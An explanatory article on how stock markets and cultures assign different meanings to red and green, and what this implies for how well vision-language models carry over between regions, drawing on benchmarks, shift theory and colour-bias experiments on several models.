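# Cultural differences in visual conventions and how well multimodal AI models carry over between regions

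## What visual conventions are and why they can defeat a model that sees well

A red number on a share-trading screen means that the price has risen in Shanghai but fallen in New York. The BBC's *Red v Green*, a short explainer on Chinese markets, describes the Shanghai colours as the reverse of those in other countries. The China Project's *A brief guide to China's stock markets and indices* (2021) attributes them to red being an auspicious colour in China. Two users can see the same red figure equally well and reach opposite conclusions about whether they made money.

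The colour of that number follows a visual convention, which is a learned rule, shared by a group, that gives meaning to a visible form such as a colour, a gesture or an icon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) traces a more general philosophical account of conventions from David Hume to David Lewis's 1969 book. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in a group's behaviour that solves a coordination problem, roughly a situation in which people gain by fitting their actions to one another's. For example, Americans drive on the right. Driving on the left would serve them just as well if everyone did it, and nobody could work out the American rule from the shape of the roads. People also didn't have to sign an agreement to establish it. *Convention for One Thought* (2026), a note on the theory, describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view.

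Price colours fit it well. Traders need everyone to read the screen the same way, and either colour would do for a rise. Some psychologists think red's link with danger is partly biological, but even if they are right, the Shanghai screens show that a group can settle comfortably on the other reading. So a viewer cannot work out the meaning from the colour alone and has to learn it from the people who use it.

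A convention reversal occurs when two groups give the same visible form opposite meanings, as with the red number. Meanings can also differ without being opposite. In Boston, a man in a green hat is probably celebrating St Patrick's Day, whereas in Chinese "wearing a green hat" means that a man's partner is unfaithful. Other forms mean something in one place and nothing in another. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) describes a guest in Japan who gives a ceramic plate with four koi on it. The gift offends because the Japanese word for four, *shi*, sounds like the word for death. A plate with three koi is harmless, and a host who doesn't know the association would see nothing wrong with four.

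### Seeing, knowing and applying

Reading the red number correctly takes three steps. The viewer has to see that the number is red, know the local rule (the convention that holds in the place and setting the image comes from), and apply it by noticing that the screen is in Shanghai and concluding that the price rose. A colour-blind trader may fail at the first step. A tourist from New York sees the red but doesn't know the rule. An analyst who learned the rule years ago can still fail to apply it and misread a Shanghai chart out of habit.

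Scholars of images made similar distinctions long before AI models existed. *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) brings several of these schemes together. Roland Barthes separated what a picture literally shows from the associations viewers bring to it. Charles Peirce sorted signs by how they relate to their objects: an icon resembles its object, an index has a causal connection with it, and a symbol depends on convention. A viewer may be able to work out a resemblance or a cause from the picture, but must already know the convention to understand a symbol. Yadav and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a thumb and forefinger making a circle, a gesture that signals approval in the United States but is deeply offensive in Turkey or Brazil.

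Tests of models also distinguish seeing from knowing. In *CultureVLM*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote one set of questions about what an image shows, another about the cultural background of the thing shown, and a third that places it in a situation and calls for a suitable response. In their example, a model may identify an eagle but not recognize it as the national emblem of the United States.

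### Why a country label is only a rough guide

The same colour can have different meanings within one country. In China, a red railway signal means stop, while red on a stockbroker's screen means rising prices. Zhang and Han (2014), in *Experience Reverses the Red Effect among Chinese Stockbrokers*, tested whether working as a broker changes how people respond to red. They gave 24 male students and 24 male stockbrokers a 30-item reasoning test, after showing each man the name of the test on a red or a green rectangle. The students averaged 22.2 correct answers after red and 25.3 after green, while the brokers did better after red, averaging 22.5 compared with 18.9 after green. Each combination of group and colour had only twelve men, and brokers differ from students in more than the colours they see at work, so the effect sizes are not very reliable. Stated preferences fit the same pattern,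 though, with eight brokers naming red as their favourite colour, compared with one student.

Country labels also hide differences between markets, since "China" can cover two opposite rules for coloring stock prices. *Up or Down?* (2013), a set of studies in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, compared participants from mainland China, where green marks a fall, with people in Hong Kong, where it marks a rise. English-language coverage can also use a different rule from the market it describes. RTTNews' preview of trading in Shanghai, *China Shares Tipped To Open In The Red*, forecasts a fall, which screens in Shanghai would show in green.

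Individuals vary too. Jiang, Zhang and Lu, in *Red Means Losses, or Not?*, warn against assuming that even most Chinese people personally connect red with gain. A trader's personal associations with red do not change what it means on the exchange's screen, but this variation is a reason not to infer how people will read a picture from their nationality. Yerukola and colleagues use countries as a practical stand-in for culture in their test, but acknowledge that norms vary within a country, region or social group. Below, "region" is shorthand for place and setting together.

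### Models, benchmarks and judges

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most combine an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, with a language model, which writes the reply. A user can give one a screenshot of a brokerage account and ask whether the day went well. If neither the request nor the screenshot states whether red marks gains or losses, the model still has to interpret the red figures, and that interpretation is its default reading.

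Colour can affect a model's judgement even when no rule gives it a meaning. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) showed four models images of sentences that mixed praise with complaint. When the positive words were coloured green, some models, most of all Qwen2-VL-7B, judged the same sentences more positive, while two others barely changed their judgements.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. NormViz, for example, includes 3,272 pairs of images covering social norms in 16 countries. The two images in a pair differ only in the detail that matters, such as the number of koi, and the model has to label each one as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral. The prompt names the country. Without that information, the task would be different, and some images would be impossible to label correctly.

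A model judge, which is a model that scores or labels images or the output of other models, can save a great deal of labour. While building NormViz, Yerukola and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade whether each candidate image showed the right objects in the right arrangement, and they kept only the images it graded "good". People from each country then checked what was left, and 3,272 of 8,456 candidate pairs survived. These checkers also had to agree on each image's cultural label, which the filter did not cover, so the drop does not measure GPT-4o's mistakes. But it does suggest that much can remain to be settled after a model has approved the contents of a picture.

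### What the image alone can settle

In the red number example, the correct label y ("rise" or "fall") depends on both the image x and the region r. A model that receives only x can at best use P(y|x), the probability of each label across all the situations in which that image appears. This probability differs between regions even when the images are the same.

Suppose a model receives many identical images of a red number. A share p come from screens where red means a rise, and the rest come from screens where red means a fall. Because the images are identical, the model cannot tell the two groups apart. If it always answers "rise", it is right with probability p, and if it always answers "fall", it is right with probability 1 − p. Switching between the answers at random gives a weighted average of the two, so the model's accuracy cannot exceed the larger of p and 1 − p.

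Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) state the general version in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*. A classifier that has only the image x does best by picking the label k with the highest P(Y = k|x), and it is then right with exactly that probability. Neither more training data of the same kind nor sharper vision can raise this limit.

If p = 0.9, a set of a thousand images has 900 from Shanghai and 100 from New York. A model that always answers "rise" scores 90% overall, but 100% on the Shanghai images and 0% on the New York ones. If it answered "rise" at random nine times in ten, to match the mix, its expected score would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Counting correct answers therefore rewards a model for ignoring the minority rule. If p = 0.5, the best possible score is 50%, the same as random guessing, even for a model that sees colours perfectly.

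Once the model is given the region and has learned both rules, every one of these images has a definite answer and the limit rises to 100%. The gain is 10 percentage points when p = 0.9 and 50 points when p = 0.5. Zhu and colleagues prove bounds on this gain for the general case. It is at most the share of cases in which the best informed classifier and the best uninformed one disagree, and at least that share weighted by the informed classifier's confidence. When a local rule has no exceptions, the informed classifier is completely confident, so the bounds are equal and the gain is exactly the minority share.

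Often a model has only a clue to the region, such as the language of the user's question. Suppose the clue points to the right region 80% of the time, whichever region that is. When p = 0.5, the best policy is to follow the clue, which raises accuracy to 80%. When p = 0.9, the clue doesn't help. Of a thousand images, it points to New York for 260, but 180 of those come from Shanghai, so "rise" is the better answer even when the clue points to New York. At this value of p, a clue improves accuracy only if it is right more than 90% of the time.

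| Share of images under one rule | Image only | Clue right 80% of the time | Clue right 95% of the time | Region known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| p = 0.5 | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |

The argument makes two assumptions that may not hold in real use. The first is that the images are identical. Full screenshots seldom are, because they may contain Chinese characters, a currency sign, or a plus or minus in front of the number, and a model that sees well can use these to identify the region or the direction of the price. The limit still applies in full to a cropped chart that shows only coloured shapes. The second assumption is that the model must choose one label. It could instead reply that the price rose if the screen is mainland Chinese and fell if it is American. That reply is correct wherever the image came from, but a benchmark that accepts only a single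 word could not score it as correct.

### How unfamiliar images differ

Better vision helps more directly when the images change but the rule for interpreting them stays the same. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023), a thesis, uses the example of a system that predicts lung disease from chest X-rays and has to work in hospitals anywhere in the world. The images look different because patients and scanners differ, but the same signs still point to the same disease. This is called covariate shift, where P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. A model that picks out the relevant features more reliably will do better in a new hospital.

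Some cultural failures come from a lack of examples, as when a model can't name a dish because its training data included few pictures of it. Liu and colleagues found that training on images and questions about culturally specific things improved their models, and that larger training sets improved them more. More varied data also helps on the standard image collections for testing models on new kinds of picture, because the correct label for a dog is the same in a photograph and a painting. Zhu and colleagues point out that a single classifier can do well across all of these collections, which is why pooling the training data is so hard to beat on them. Success on these collections is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle conventions whose meaning reverses between regions.

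The red number is a case of concept shift, where P(y|x) changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, illustrates this with soft drinks, which have different names in different parts of the United States. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, restate an earlier result that a model's error in a new place is at most the sum of its error in the old place, a term for the difference in the images, and a term for the difference in the labelling rule. When the images are identical but the labels are fully reversed, the image term is 0 and the labelling term is 1, so the bound gives no guarantee about the model's error.

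The actual outcome is the worst the inequality permits. The two rules always give opposite answers, so a model that reads red numbers with 98% accuracy in New York, and gives the same answers in Shanghai, scores 2% there. If better perception raises its New York accuracy to 99%, its Shanghai score falls to 1%.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of dataset shift for any system that learns from examples, because no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. The system needs outside information about the change, such as new labelled examples. A model that has already learned both colour rules only has to find out which one the screen uses.

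## What red and green mean in different stock markets

Stock markets use at least three colour rules for rising and falling prices, and many trading apps let users choose between them. Knowing whether a screen comes from China or the United States is therefore not enough to tell which rule it follows.

### Which markets use which colours

Japan Exchange Group's *東証Arrows バイリンガル案内* (2026), a bilingual visitors' guide to the Tokyo Stock Exchange, explains the colours on the exchange's price board, which show how each share's latest price compares with the previous day's close. According to the guide, markets around the world generally show rises in green and falls in red. It says Japan shows rises in red because red and white are traditional colours of celebration there, and it gives a similar reason for red rises in China, Taiwan and Korea.

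The mainland Chinese broker Huaxin Securities, 华鑫证券 (2025), describes in its app manual a page that shows net inflows of money into each industry's shares in red and net outflows in green, so the mainland colours apply to more than prices. In the United States, Interactive Brokers' *What do the different colors of text on the market data line* lists green for an upward movement in price or quantity and orange or red for a downward one. *Price is down/Price is up*, a guide from the American broker StoneX, gives light green as the default for a rising price.

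South Korean markets use red for up and blue for down, according to Choi, Lee and Banerjee (2019) in *Asymmetric effect of context-specific color priming on interpretation of ambiguous news articles*. Hong Kong uses green for up and red for down, according to both *Up or Down?* and Jiang and colleagues.

| Market | Rising price | Falling price |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Red | Green |
| Hong Kong | Green | Red |
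| South Korea | Red | Blue |
| Japan | Red | – |
| Taiwan | Red | – |
| United States | Green | Red |
| Europe | Green | Red |

A dash marks a colour that the Tokyo guide does not name. The evidence for Europe is weaker than the evidence for the United States or mainland China because it comes from the guide's general statement about world markets, which mentions no European exchange.

*Up or Down?* wrongly says that the colours used in mainland China are reversed "elsewhere". Japan, Taiwan and South Korea also use red for rises. South Korea uses blue for falls, so an American who mentally swapped red and green would read rising prices in Seoul correctly but wouldn't know what blue meant. Neither would a trader from Shanghai.

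Not all Asian markets use red for rises. In India, Zerodha's *Why do the colour on bar charts and volume bars not match* describes green for a rise and red for a fall. A culture's fondness for red isn't enough to predict its market's colours either. The link between red and celebration may explain why Tokyo and Shanghai adopted red for rises, but people in Hong Kong give red envelopes at the Lunar New Year, as people on the mainland do, and their stock market shows gains in green.

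### When the app or the user picks the colours

A market's usual colour convention is a good first guess at the colours on a screen, but the app and its settings determine which ones appear. Moomoo's *How to set green up and red down?* directs users of that trading app to a "Quote Color" option on phone and desktop. Stock Events' *Chart Colours* offers the American, mainland Chinese and Korean colour pairs in one menu. StoneX lets users choose new colours for rises and falls.

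A stock app screenshot from a Hong Kong phone could show gains in either green or red, so knowing where it came from isn't enough to interpret the colors. Webull's *What’s the meaning behind different colors in Tick by Tick*, a help page for Hong Kong customers, mentions green for up and red for down only as an example of what a user might set. Futu, a broker headquartered in the city, describes a display with red for up and green for down.

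The share on the screen can also be misleading, because the company's name identifies the market where it trades, but the app may use another market's colours. Huaxin's app, which a mainland broker designed for mainland customers, lists Hong Kong shares, global indexes and foreign currencies alongside mainland shares. A person in Shanghai may therefore use it to follow a Hong Kong company.

Some users need other colours because they can't easily tell red from green. Android Developers' *人人皆宜的财富钥匙*, a case study of Futu's Futubull app, estimates that 5% to 8% of men and 0.5% of women have a colour-vision deficiency. Those users had to make an extra effort to work out price movements from symbols and figures. Moomoo's *Customize Watchlists* describes a pink and green alternative for people who need a clearer contrast. No national convention covers pink, so someone new to this colour scheme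 would have to look for a plus or minus sign to tell rises from falls.

### What "up" is measured against

Even a viewer who knows what the colours mean can misread a screen by assuming they compare the price with the wrong earlier price. This happens easily with a candlestick chart, where each bar, or candle, shows the opening, closing, highest and lowest prices for one period. On Futu, the colour of the current price depends on whether it is above or below yesterday's close. The colour of a candle instead depends on whether the price closed above or below where it opened in that period.

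Suppose a share closed yesterday at 100, opened this morning at 106 and closed today at 103. Futu uses red for up and green for down in both the price and the candle. It shows the price in red because 103 is above yesterday's close, and today's candle in green because 103 is below this morning's open.

On Zerodha in India, the same day would produce a similar mismatch with the colours reversed. The candle would be red because the price fell during the day. The volume bar, which shows how many shares changed hands, would be green because Zerodha colours it by comparing the close with the previous candle's close.

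In Webull's list of individual trades, the colours instead show whether a trade happened at the ask price or the bid price. When the app is set to use green for up, green marks a trade at the ask, the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell, and red marks a trade at the bid, the highest price anyone is offering to pay. A green trade can therefore appear in the list while the share is down on the day. A question such as "Did the price rise?" has a definite answer only if it is clear which two prices to compare.

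### How market colours influence people

The colours a stock market uses can influence people's judgements outside trading. *Up or Down?* covers three studies comparing participants from mainland China and Hong Kong. The first study had one part on economic growth and another on consumption trends. Mainland participants predicted stronger growth when the materials were in red than when they were in green, and Hong Kong participants did the opposite.

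The second study looked at implicit associations, which people reveal indirectly rather than state. Mainland participants linked red with up and green with down, while Hong Kong participants again showed the reverse. In the third study, participants predicted how various scenarios would turn out. Mainland participants were more likely to predict a good outcome when they read the scenario in red, and Hong Kong participants when they read it in green.

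Red is a lucky colour in both mainland China and Hong Kong, so luck alone cannot easily explain why it made the mainland participants more optimistic but not the Hong Kong participants. The two groups' responses differed in the same way as their stock markets' colour conventions. This does not prove that price screens caused the difference, since the mainland and Hong Kong also differ in their schools, media and politics.

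Choi and colleagues had Americans and South Koreans read news articles about a company and predict its share price. Americans interpreted the news more favourably when the background was green, and Koreans did so when it was red. The colours for falling prices, red in the United States and blue in South Korea, did not make readers from those countries more pessimistic.

The same red background made one group more hopeful and had little effect on the other. Two further studies found that this bias was stronger when the article was ambiguous, which makes sense because a clear report leaves less to interpret. It was also stronger among people who recognised the colour's meaning in their own stock market. This second result is the paper's best evidence that the market rule matters, because a general liking for red or green would not depend on knowing how a stock exchange uses the colour.

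### Does red make people cautious anyway?

The American result is slightly surprising, given how often psychologists link red with danger. In eight experiments reported in *Visual Finance*, Bazley, Cronqvist and Mormann (2017) did find that showing financial data in red made people less willing to take risks and influenced their expectations of future share returns and their trading decisions. Yellow and blue did not have the same effects. Red had no effect on colour-blind participants, which suggests that the colour itself was responsible and not some other feature of the display.

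These findings need not contradict those of Choi and colleagues. Bazley and colleagues coloured the financial data, while Choi and colleagues coloured the background of a news article. People may treat a red figure as information about an investment and pay less attention to a red background. Participants in the two studies also made different decisions, and someone can become more reluctant to gamble without becoming more pessimistic about a company.

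Red had weaker effects in China, where Bazley and colleagues point out that the colour represents prosperity, but the effects did not reverse. Red should have made Chinese participants bolder if they responded only to their market's rule, and as cautious as everyone else if red were a danger signal that learning could not change. Each person may feel both influences, which partly cancel out. Or some Chinese participants may respond to red as good news and others as bad news, so that the average hides two strong effects. The average alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but studies of groups and individuals within China can help.

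### Different meanings within one population

In Zhang and Han's experiment, red lowered test scores for Chinese students but raised them for stockbrokers, which supports the idea that groups within a country can respond to the colour in opposite ways. Participants saw the colour for only five seconds before each task, and none guessed that the experiment was about colour and performance. The brokers had worked as brokers for about two and a half years on average, so a fairly short career may be enough to change the response.

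The groups were small, though, so the margin of error is wide. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 7.1 points for red's benefit to the brokers, so the benefit may have been large or close to zero. The difference between the two groups' responses is better established, at about 6.7 points with an interval of roughly 2.6 to 10.7.

The reason for the difference is less clear. Zhang and Han suggest that students try to avoid red because it feels threatening, while brokers are drawn to it because it means success at work. They tested this directly and found no effect of colour or occupation on whether the men preferred easy questions, on the goals they set themselves, or on a picture-matching task meant to detect avoidance. The men's stated colour preferences do fit the explanation. Half of the students named red as their least favourite colour,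 compared with none of the brokers, and most of the brokers who liked red best connected this with their job. Still, experience with stock screens isn't the only possible explanation for the difference, because people choose to become brokers and these brokers scored three points lower than the students overall.

Jiang and colleagues looked at individuals instead of occupations. In three studies, they showed Americans and Chinese people red or green during tests of risk-taking, and measured how strongly each person associated the two colours with gain or loss. In one task, participants pumped up an animated balloon. Each pump earned a point, but they lost all their points if the balloon burst. In another, they stated the most they would pay to enter various lotteries.

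Some people's associations differed from the usual ones in their country. In the lottery task, green made Americans who connected it with losses more cautious, although it stands for gains in American markets. In the balloon task, a colour that normally signals loss, such as green in China, led people to take more risks if they personally connected it with gain.

Jiang and colleagues interpret this as cultural reactance, an exaggerated response by people whose own associations conflict with those around them. They do not know how common such people are or how much the effect matters outside the laboratory. But their results show why red's weak average effect in China could hide strong responses in both directions.

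### Colours without a stock market

The studies so far mostly concern money or performance. In *A systematic investigation of conceptual colour associations*, Tham, Sowden and colleagues (2019) asked what people associate with colours when they have no particular setting in mind. They recruited English speakers in the UK, English-speaking Chinese students in the UK, and Chinese speakers in Shanghai who were not classed as bilingual.

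In the first experiment, 80 people looked at sets of coloured tiles and wrote down ideas they associated with each colour, leaving out objects such as grass. A separate group sorted these ideas into categories, and the researchers kept those that enough people had listed and had linked mainly to one or two colours. They read these ideas aloud to 120 new participants, 40 from each language group, who chose matching colours from a board of 330 tiles. Testing in both directions was a useful check because someone who thinks of danger on seeing red might still choose black on hearing the word "danger".

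In both experiments, all three groups associated white with purity, black with negative ideas such as fear and death, and green with freshness, health or nature. Red and green each had some meanings that the groups shared and others that were local.

| Colour | English speakers | Chinese–English bilinguals | Chinese speakers in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Danger, stop, anger, passion | Anger, enthusiasm, heat | Danger, excitement, fieriness |
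| Green | Freshness, nature, envy | Health | Freshness, vitality, hope |

Both the English speakers and the Shanghai group connected red with danger. The two Chinese groups connected it with enthusiasm or excitement, while only the English speakers connected it with sexual attraction. Gain and loss do not appear among any group's associations with either colour, even though Shanghai's stock exchange uses red for gains. People may not think of the market meaning until they are looking at a market.

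The participants were mostly women aged 18 to 25, so retired investors might have given different answers. Danger is also missing from the bilinguals' list, but up to three of the 23 bilingual participants could have written it down, because the researchers kept an idea only if at least four of them had listed it.

English and Shanghai speakers both associate red with danger, but some groups may learn its other common meanings less well than others. Tham and colleagues cite studies, published between 1981 and 2001, in which people matched words with colours from a short list. Every American participant matched "stop" with red, compared with 66.4% of participants in Hong Kong and 48.5% in Yunnan, a province in south-western China. For "go" and green, the figures were 99.2%, 62.6% and 44.7%. Traffic in Yunnan has changed a great deal since then, so the figures may be out of date, but they suggest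 that people have to learn even the meanings of traffic light colours.

"Red means gain in China" describes the usual price display on the mainland well, but it doesn't explain well what red means to Chinese people, some of whom would think first of danger. It is also wrong for a Hong Kong exchange display and could be wrong for a mainland user who has changed the app's settings. Someone writing a test question with a single correct answer would do better to ask whether a red price on a mainland screen with default colours is above or below yesterday's close.

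## How models come to treat green as good and red as bad

Developers train a vision-language model in several stages on pictures and text they have collected, and any stage could lead it to treat green as good and red as bad. Researchers have measured how training shapes a model's associations, but mostly for gender, geography and emotion. The idea that models learn the meanings of colours in the same way is an inference, which experiments on finished models can partly check.

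### From captions to colour associations

Training starts with pictures and their accompanying text, usually from web pages. Suppose green charts often have captions about profits and red charts have captions about losses. The data then link green with good news and red with bad news, even if no caption says so.

The strength of that link depends on where the pictures come from. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) matched English captions about 20 common things, such as houses and flags, from three large datasets to countries. Among captions that mentioned a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0%, compared with 3.8% for Africa and 1.8% for South America. In Spanish captions from one of the datasets, South America's share was 26.4%. A developer who keeps only English captions therefore changes which countries' conventions appear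 most often in the training data. But these figures count places, so they don't show how often green marks a gain.

Developers then use such pairs to train a vision encoder. CLIP, an influential encoder that OpenAI published in 2021, learned by matching pictures to captions. It turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and training makes a picture's list more similar to its own caption's list and less similar to other captions' lists. If green pictures often come with cheerful captions, greenness helps the encoder match them, so training moves the numbers for green pictures closer to those for cheerful words.

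Measurements of gender bias support this account of how encoders pick up associations from their training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a widely used collection of about 400 million image-text pairs and counted how often each gender appeared in pictures alongside particular categories in the text. A linear formula based on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The study did not test colour associations, but they probably form in a similar way, because nothing in the matching process is specific to gender.

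The encoder's output goes to a language model, which has usually already been trained on a huge amount of text. English phrases such as "in the red" and "green light" could give the model colour associations before it receives any images. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) tested how much this earlier training matters by connecting the same CLIP encoder to two language models, Llama 2 and Baichuan2. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text, and Baichuan2 on a balanced mix of English and Chinese.

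Both systems had to name the emotions in paintings that English speakers had found pleasant and Chinese speakers unpleasant, or the reverse. With Chinese prompts, the Llama 2 system scored 2.47 times as high against the English speakers' labels as against the Chinese speakers' labels, while the ratio for the Baichuan2 system was only 1.23. With English prompts, the ratio was again lower for Baichuan2 (2.71) than for Llama 2 (3.45). The two systems differ in more than their languages, but the experiment is good evidence that the text a model is trained on affects how it interprets pictures.

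For a colour to make a reply more positive, it also has to affect the model's representation of good and bad. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) gives some evidence that pictures and text share such a representation. In three models, the directions representing emotions in text partly matched those for images, and the difference between pleasant and unpleasant was relatively stable across sources. The images showed faces and scenes, so it is still an inference that a plain patch of green affects this representation too.

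Finally, developers tune the combined model on example questions and answers, and often on people's ratings of its replies. This can change its interpretations considerably. When Ananthram and colleagues replaced half the English training examples for the Baichuan2 system with Chinese ones, its ratio for English prompts rose from 2.71 to 5.50. The extra Chinese apparently taught the model to separate the two groups' views more sharply by language. Tuning could separate colour rules in the same way, or strengthen one rule if most examples come from places where green means a gain.

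### How a majority becomes a default reading

A model can turn a majority in its training data into an answer that it gives almost every time. Suppose that 90% of the relevant training examples follow a red price with the word "fall" and 10% with "rise", and that nothing else in the examples identifies the market. The model gives "fall" a probability q. Training penalises it by −ln q when the next word is "fall" and by −ln(1 − q) when it is "rise", so the average penalty is

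L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q).

This is lowest when 0.9/q = 0.1/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.9. The model then matches the mix in the data and still gives the minority convention a probability of 10%.

That 10% can disappear from the model's answers, even though the model has learned that red sometimes means a rise. Many tests have the model choose its most probable word every time, so it always answers "fall". Other systems choose at random but favour more likely words, using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares both probabilities and rescales them, so "fall" comes up about 99% of the time (0.81/(0.81 + 0.01)).

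The 90% figure is invented, and real training data contain clues about which market is shown that a model can learn to use. But a model with a strong default reading can still ignore them. *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (2025) uses the term "symbolic shortcuts" for cases in which a model links something it sees, such as fire, directly to a common association, such as a festival, and neglects the context. A model would make the same kind of error with share prices if it saw red on a screen full of Chinese characters and reported a loss.

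### What happens when words change colour

Ide and colleagues tested colour associations directly in finished models. They made 100 short sentences from templates, such as one about a system that is excellent but has a terrible design. They turned each sentence into an image of black text on a white background, then recoloured either the positive or the negative words. With six colours at three strengths, this made 2 × 6 × 3 = 36 coloured versions, or 37 conditions including the all-black one. Even the strongest red was fairly dark, at 136 out of 255.

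The models had to label every image as positive, neutral or negative, which the researchers scored as +1, 0 or −1. The sentiment bias of a colour condition c is the average score in that condition minus the average score for black text:

B_c = (1/N) Σ m(ŷ_i,c) − (1/N) Σ m(ŷ_i,black)

Here N is the number of sentences, ŷ is the model's label for a sentence, and m converts the label to a number.

Suppose a model labels 30 of 100 sentences in black text positive, 30 neutral and 40 negative. Its average score is (30 − 40)/100 = −0.10. When the positive words are green instead, it labels 55 sentences positive, 22 neutral and 23 negative, for an average of (55 − 23)/100 = +0.32. The bias is 0.32 − (−0.10) = +0.42.

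This is the largest positive bias that Ide and colleagues found, for Qwen2-VL-7B. If every change was in the positive direction, it could come from 42 sentences moving one step, for example from neutral to positive, or from 21 moving two steps, from negative to positive. It therefore doesn't mean that 42% of the labels changed from negative to positive.

| Model | Largest positive bias | Largest negative bias | Range, short sentences | Range, long sentences |
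|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Qwen2-VL's results were most positive when the positive words were green or blue, and most negative when the negative words were red. Stronger colours tended to have larger effects on Qwen2-VL and IDEFICS2, so these effects are unlikely to be due to chance. By contrast, LLaVA-Mistral's largest bias was +0.03, a net change of one step in three sentences.

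The pattern changed with 100 longer sentences that had all the positive words in one half and all the negative words in the other. Qwen2-VL's and LLaVA-Mistral's answers matched the second half every time, whatever the colours, so their ranges were zero. IDEFICS2's answers matched the first half 93% of the time, but its range rose to 0.78. Ide and colleagues conclude that colour becomes secondary to position in long sentences, which is true of Qwen2-VL, previously the model most sensitive to colour, but not of IDEFICS2.

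The LLaVA models may have resisted colour partly because they read the text poorly. In a separate test, all four models answered questions about paragraphs shown as images, with text in shades from nearly black to nearly white. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer, Qwen2-VL scored 0.745 and both LLaVA models scored about 0.05. They must have had some ability to read, since LLaVA-Mistral matched the second half of every long sentence. Poor reading doesn't guarantee resistance to colour, because IDEFICS2 did just as badly on the paragraphs and still reacted strongly to colour.

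### Does red mean bad, or does it just stand out?

On a Shanghai price screen, colour is part of the evidence for the right answer. In Ide and colleagues' sentences it is a distraction, because "terrible" means the same thing in red as in black. A colour can distract a model because the model has learned to associate it with something good or bad, or simply because it makes a word stand out. These explanations make different predictions about some of the conditions:

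| Change to the text | If green means good and red means bad | If colour only draws attention |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words in green | More positive | More positive |
| Negative words in red | More negative | More negative |
| Positive words in red | More negative | More positive |
| Negative words in green | More positive | More negative |

Qwen2-VL's two largest shifts came from the first two rows, where both explanations predict the same result. Positive words also counted for more in blue, which fits the attention explanation better because blue has no comparable link with approval. The bottom two rows are a much better test of whether the colours have a good or bad meaning for the model.

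Ide and colleagues also looked for colour meanings inside CLIP. They made images of six individual words, including "good" and "bad", and gradually changed the colour of the text. They measured how far CLIP's embedding of each image moved along the direction from the word "bad" to the word "good". The images scored relatively high when the text was green, as the green-good account predicts, but they scored lowest when it was near blue, not near red.

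The probe supports half of the expected pattern, but it doesn't match Qwen2-VL's behaviour, because blue lowered the score in CLIP but helped positive words in Qwen2-VL. Ide and colleagues caution that CLIP stands in for the encoders of all four models, so the result may not explain each of them. The LLaVA models do use a CLIP encoder, yet they were the two that barely reacted to colour, so a small shift in the encoder evidently doesn't have to affect the final answer.

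Colour can also affect a model's performance when the task has nothing to do with good and bad. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, gave nine models photographs with two marked points and asked which point was closer to the camera. Llama 4 Scout did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash when the markers were red, but Gemini 2.5 Flash came top of all nine when they were blue. The distances were the same in both versions, so a colour meaning such as "danger" or "loss" is unlikely to explain the change.

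Feng and colleagues suspect that some models have become too used to red markers, which were the usual style in an earlier benchmark. People often use red circles and boxes to point things out in pictures, and researchers do the same with models. Girrbach and colleagues drew a red frame around a person to tell a model whom to describe. If a model has learned that red means "look here", the word "terrible" could influence it more when printed in red than in black, even if the model hasn't learned to treat red as bad.

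The marker's size and the position of its label generally affected accuracy more than its colour did. Even barely visible differences in image compression changed the models' ranking. If a model's answers change when a colour changes, that is therefore weak evidence about what the model associates with the colour, unless the answers change in the direction the association predicts.

### When colour helps and when it misleads

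Colour is often useful to a model, so removing it from every image would be a poor solution. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on 11 tasks, such as naming an object's colour, counting objects of a given colour and finding camouflaged animals, then repeated the questions with the images in greyscale. Accuracy fell on most tasks, which shows that the models had been using colour. On optical illusions and camouflage, where colour misleads the viewer, most models did better in greyscale.

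They also tested questions that had nothing to do with colour. They made nine recoloured versions of each of 493 images, and a model passed only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions. InternVL2.5-78B passed for 86.2% of the images and GPT-4o for 46.2%. This scoring is strict, since a model that got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass for only about 60% of the images (0.95¹⁰). Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its result to 69.9%, so some of its errors came from its reasoning rather than from a limit on what it could see.

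The models also had trouble recognising colours. The best model scored 82.9% on the colour-recognition questions, while people scored 92.0%. A model that calls a red price a gain may therefore have mistaken the colour, so a test of what colours mean should check colour recognition separately. None of ColorBench's 11 tasks covers what a colour stands for in a particular place, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can read prices in Shanghai correctly.

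### A cleaner test of green against red

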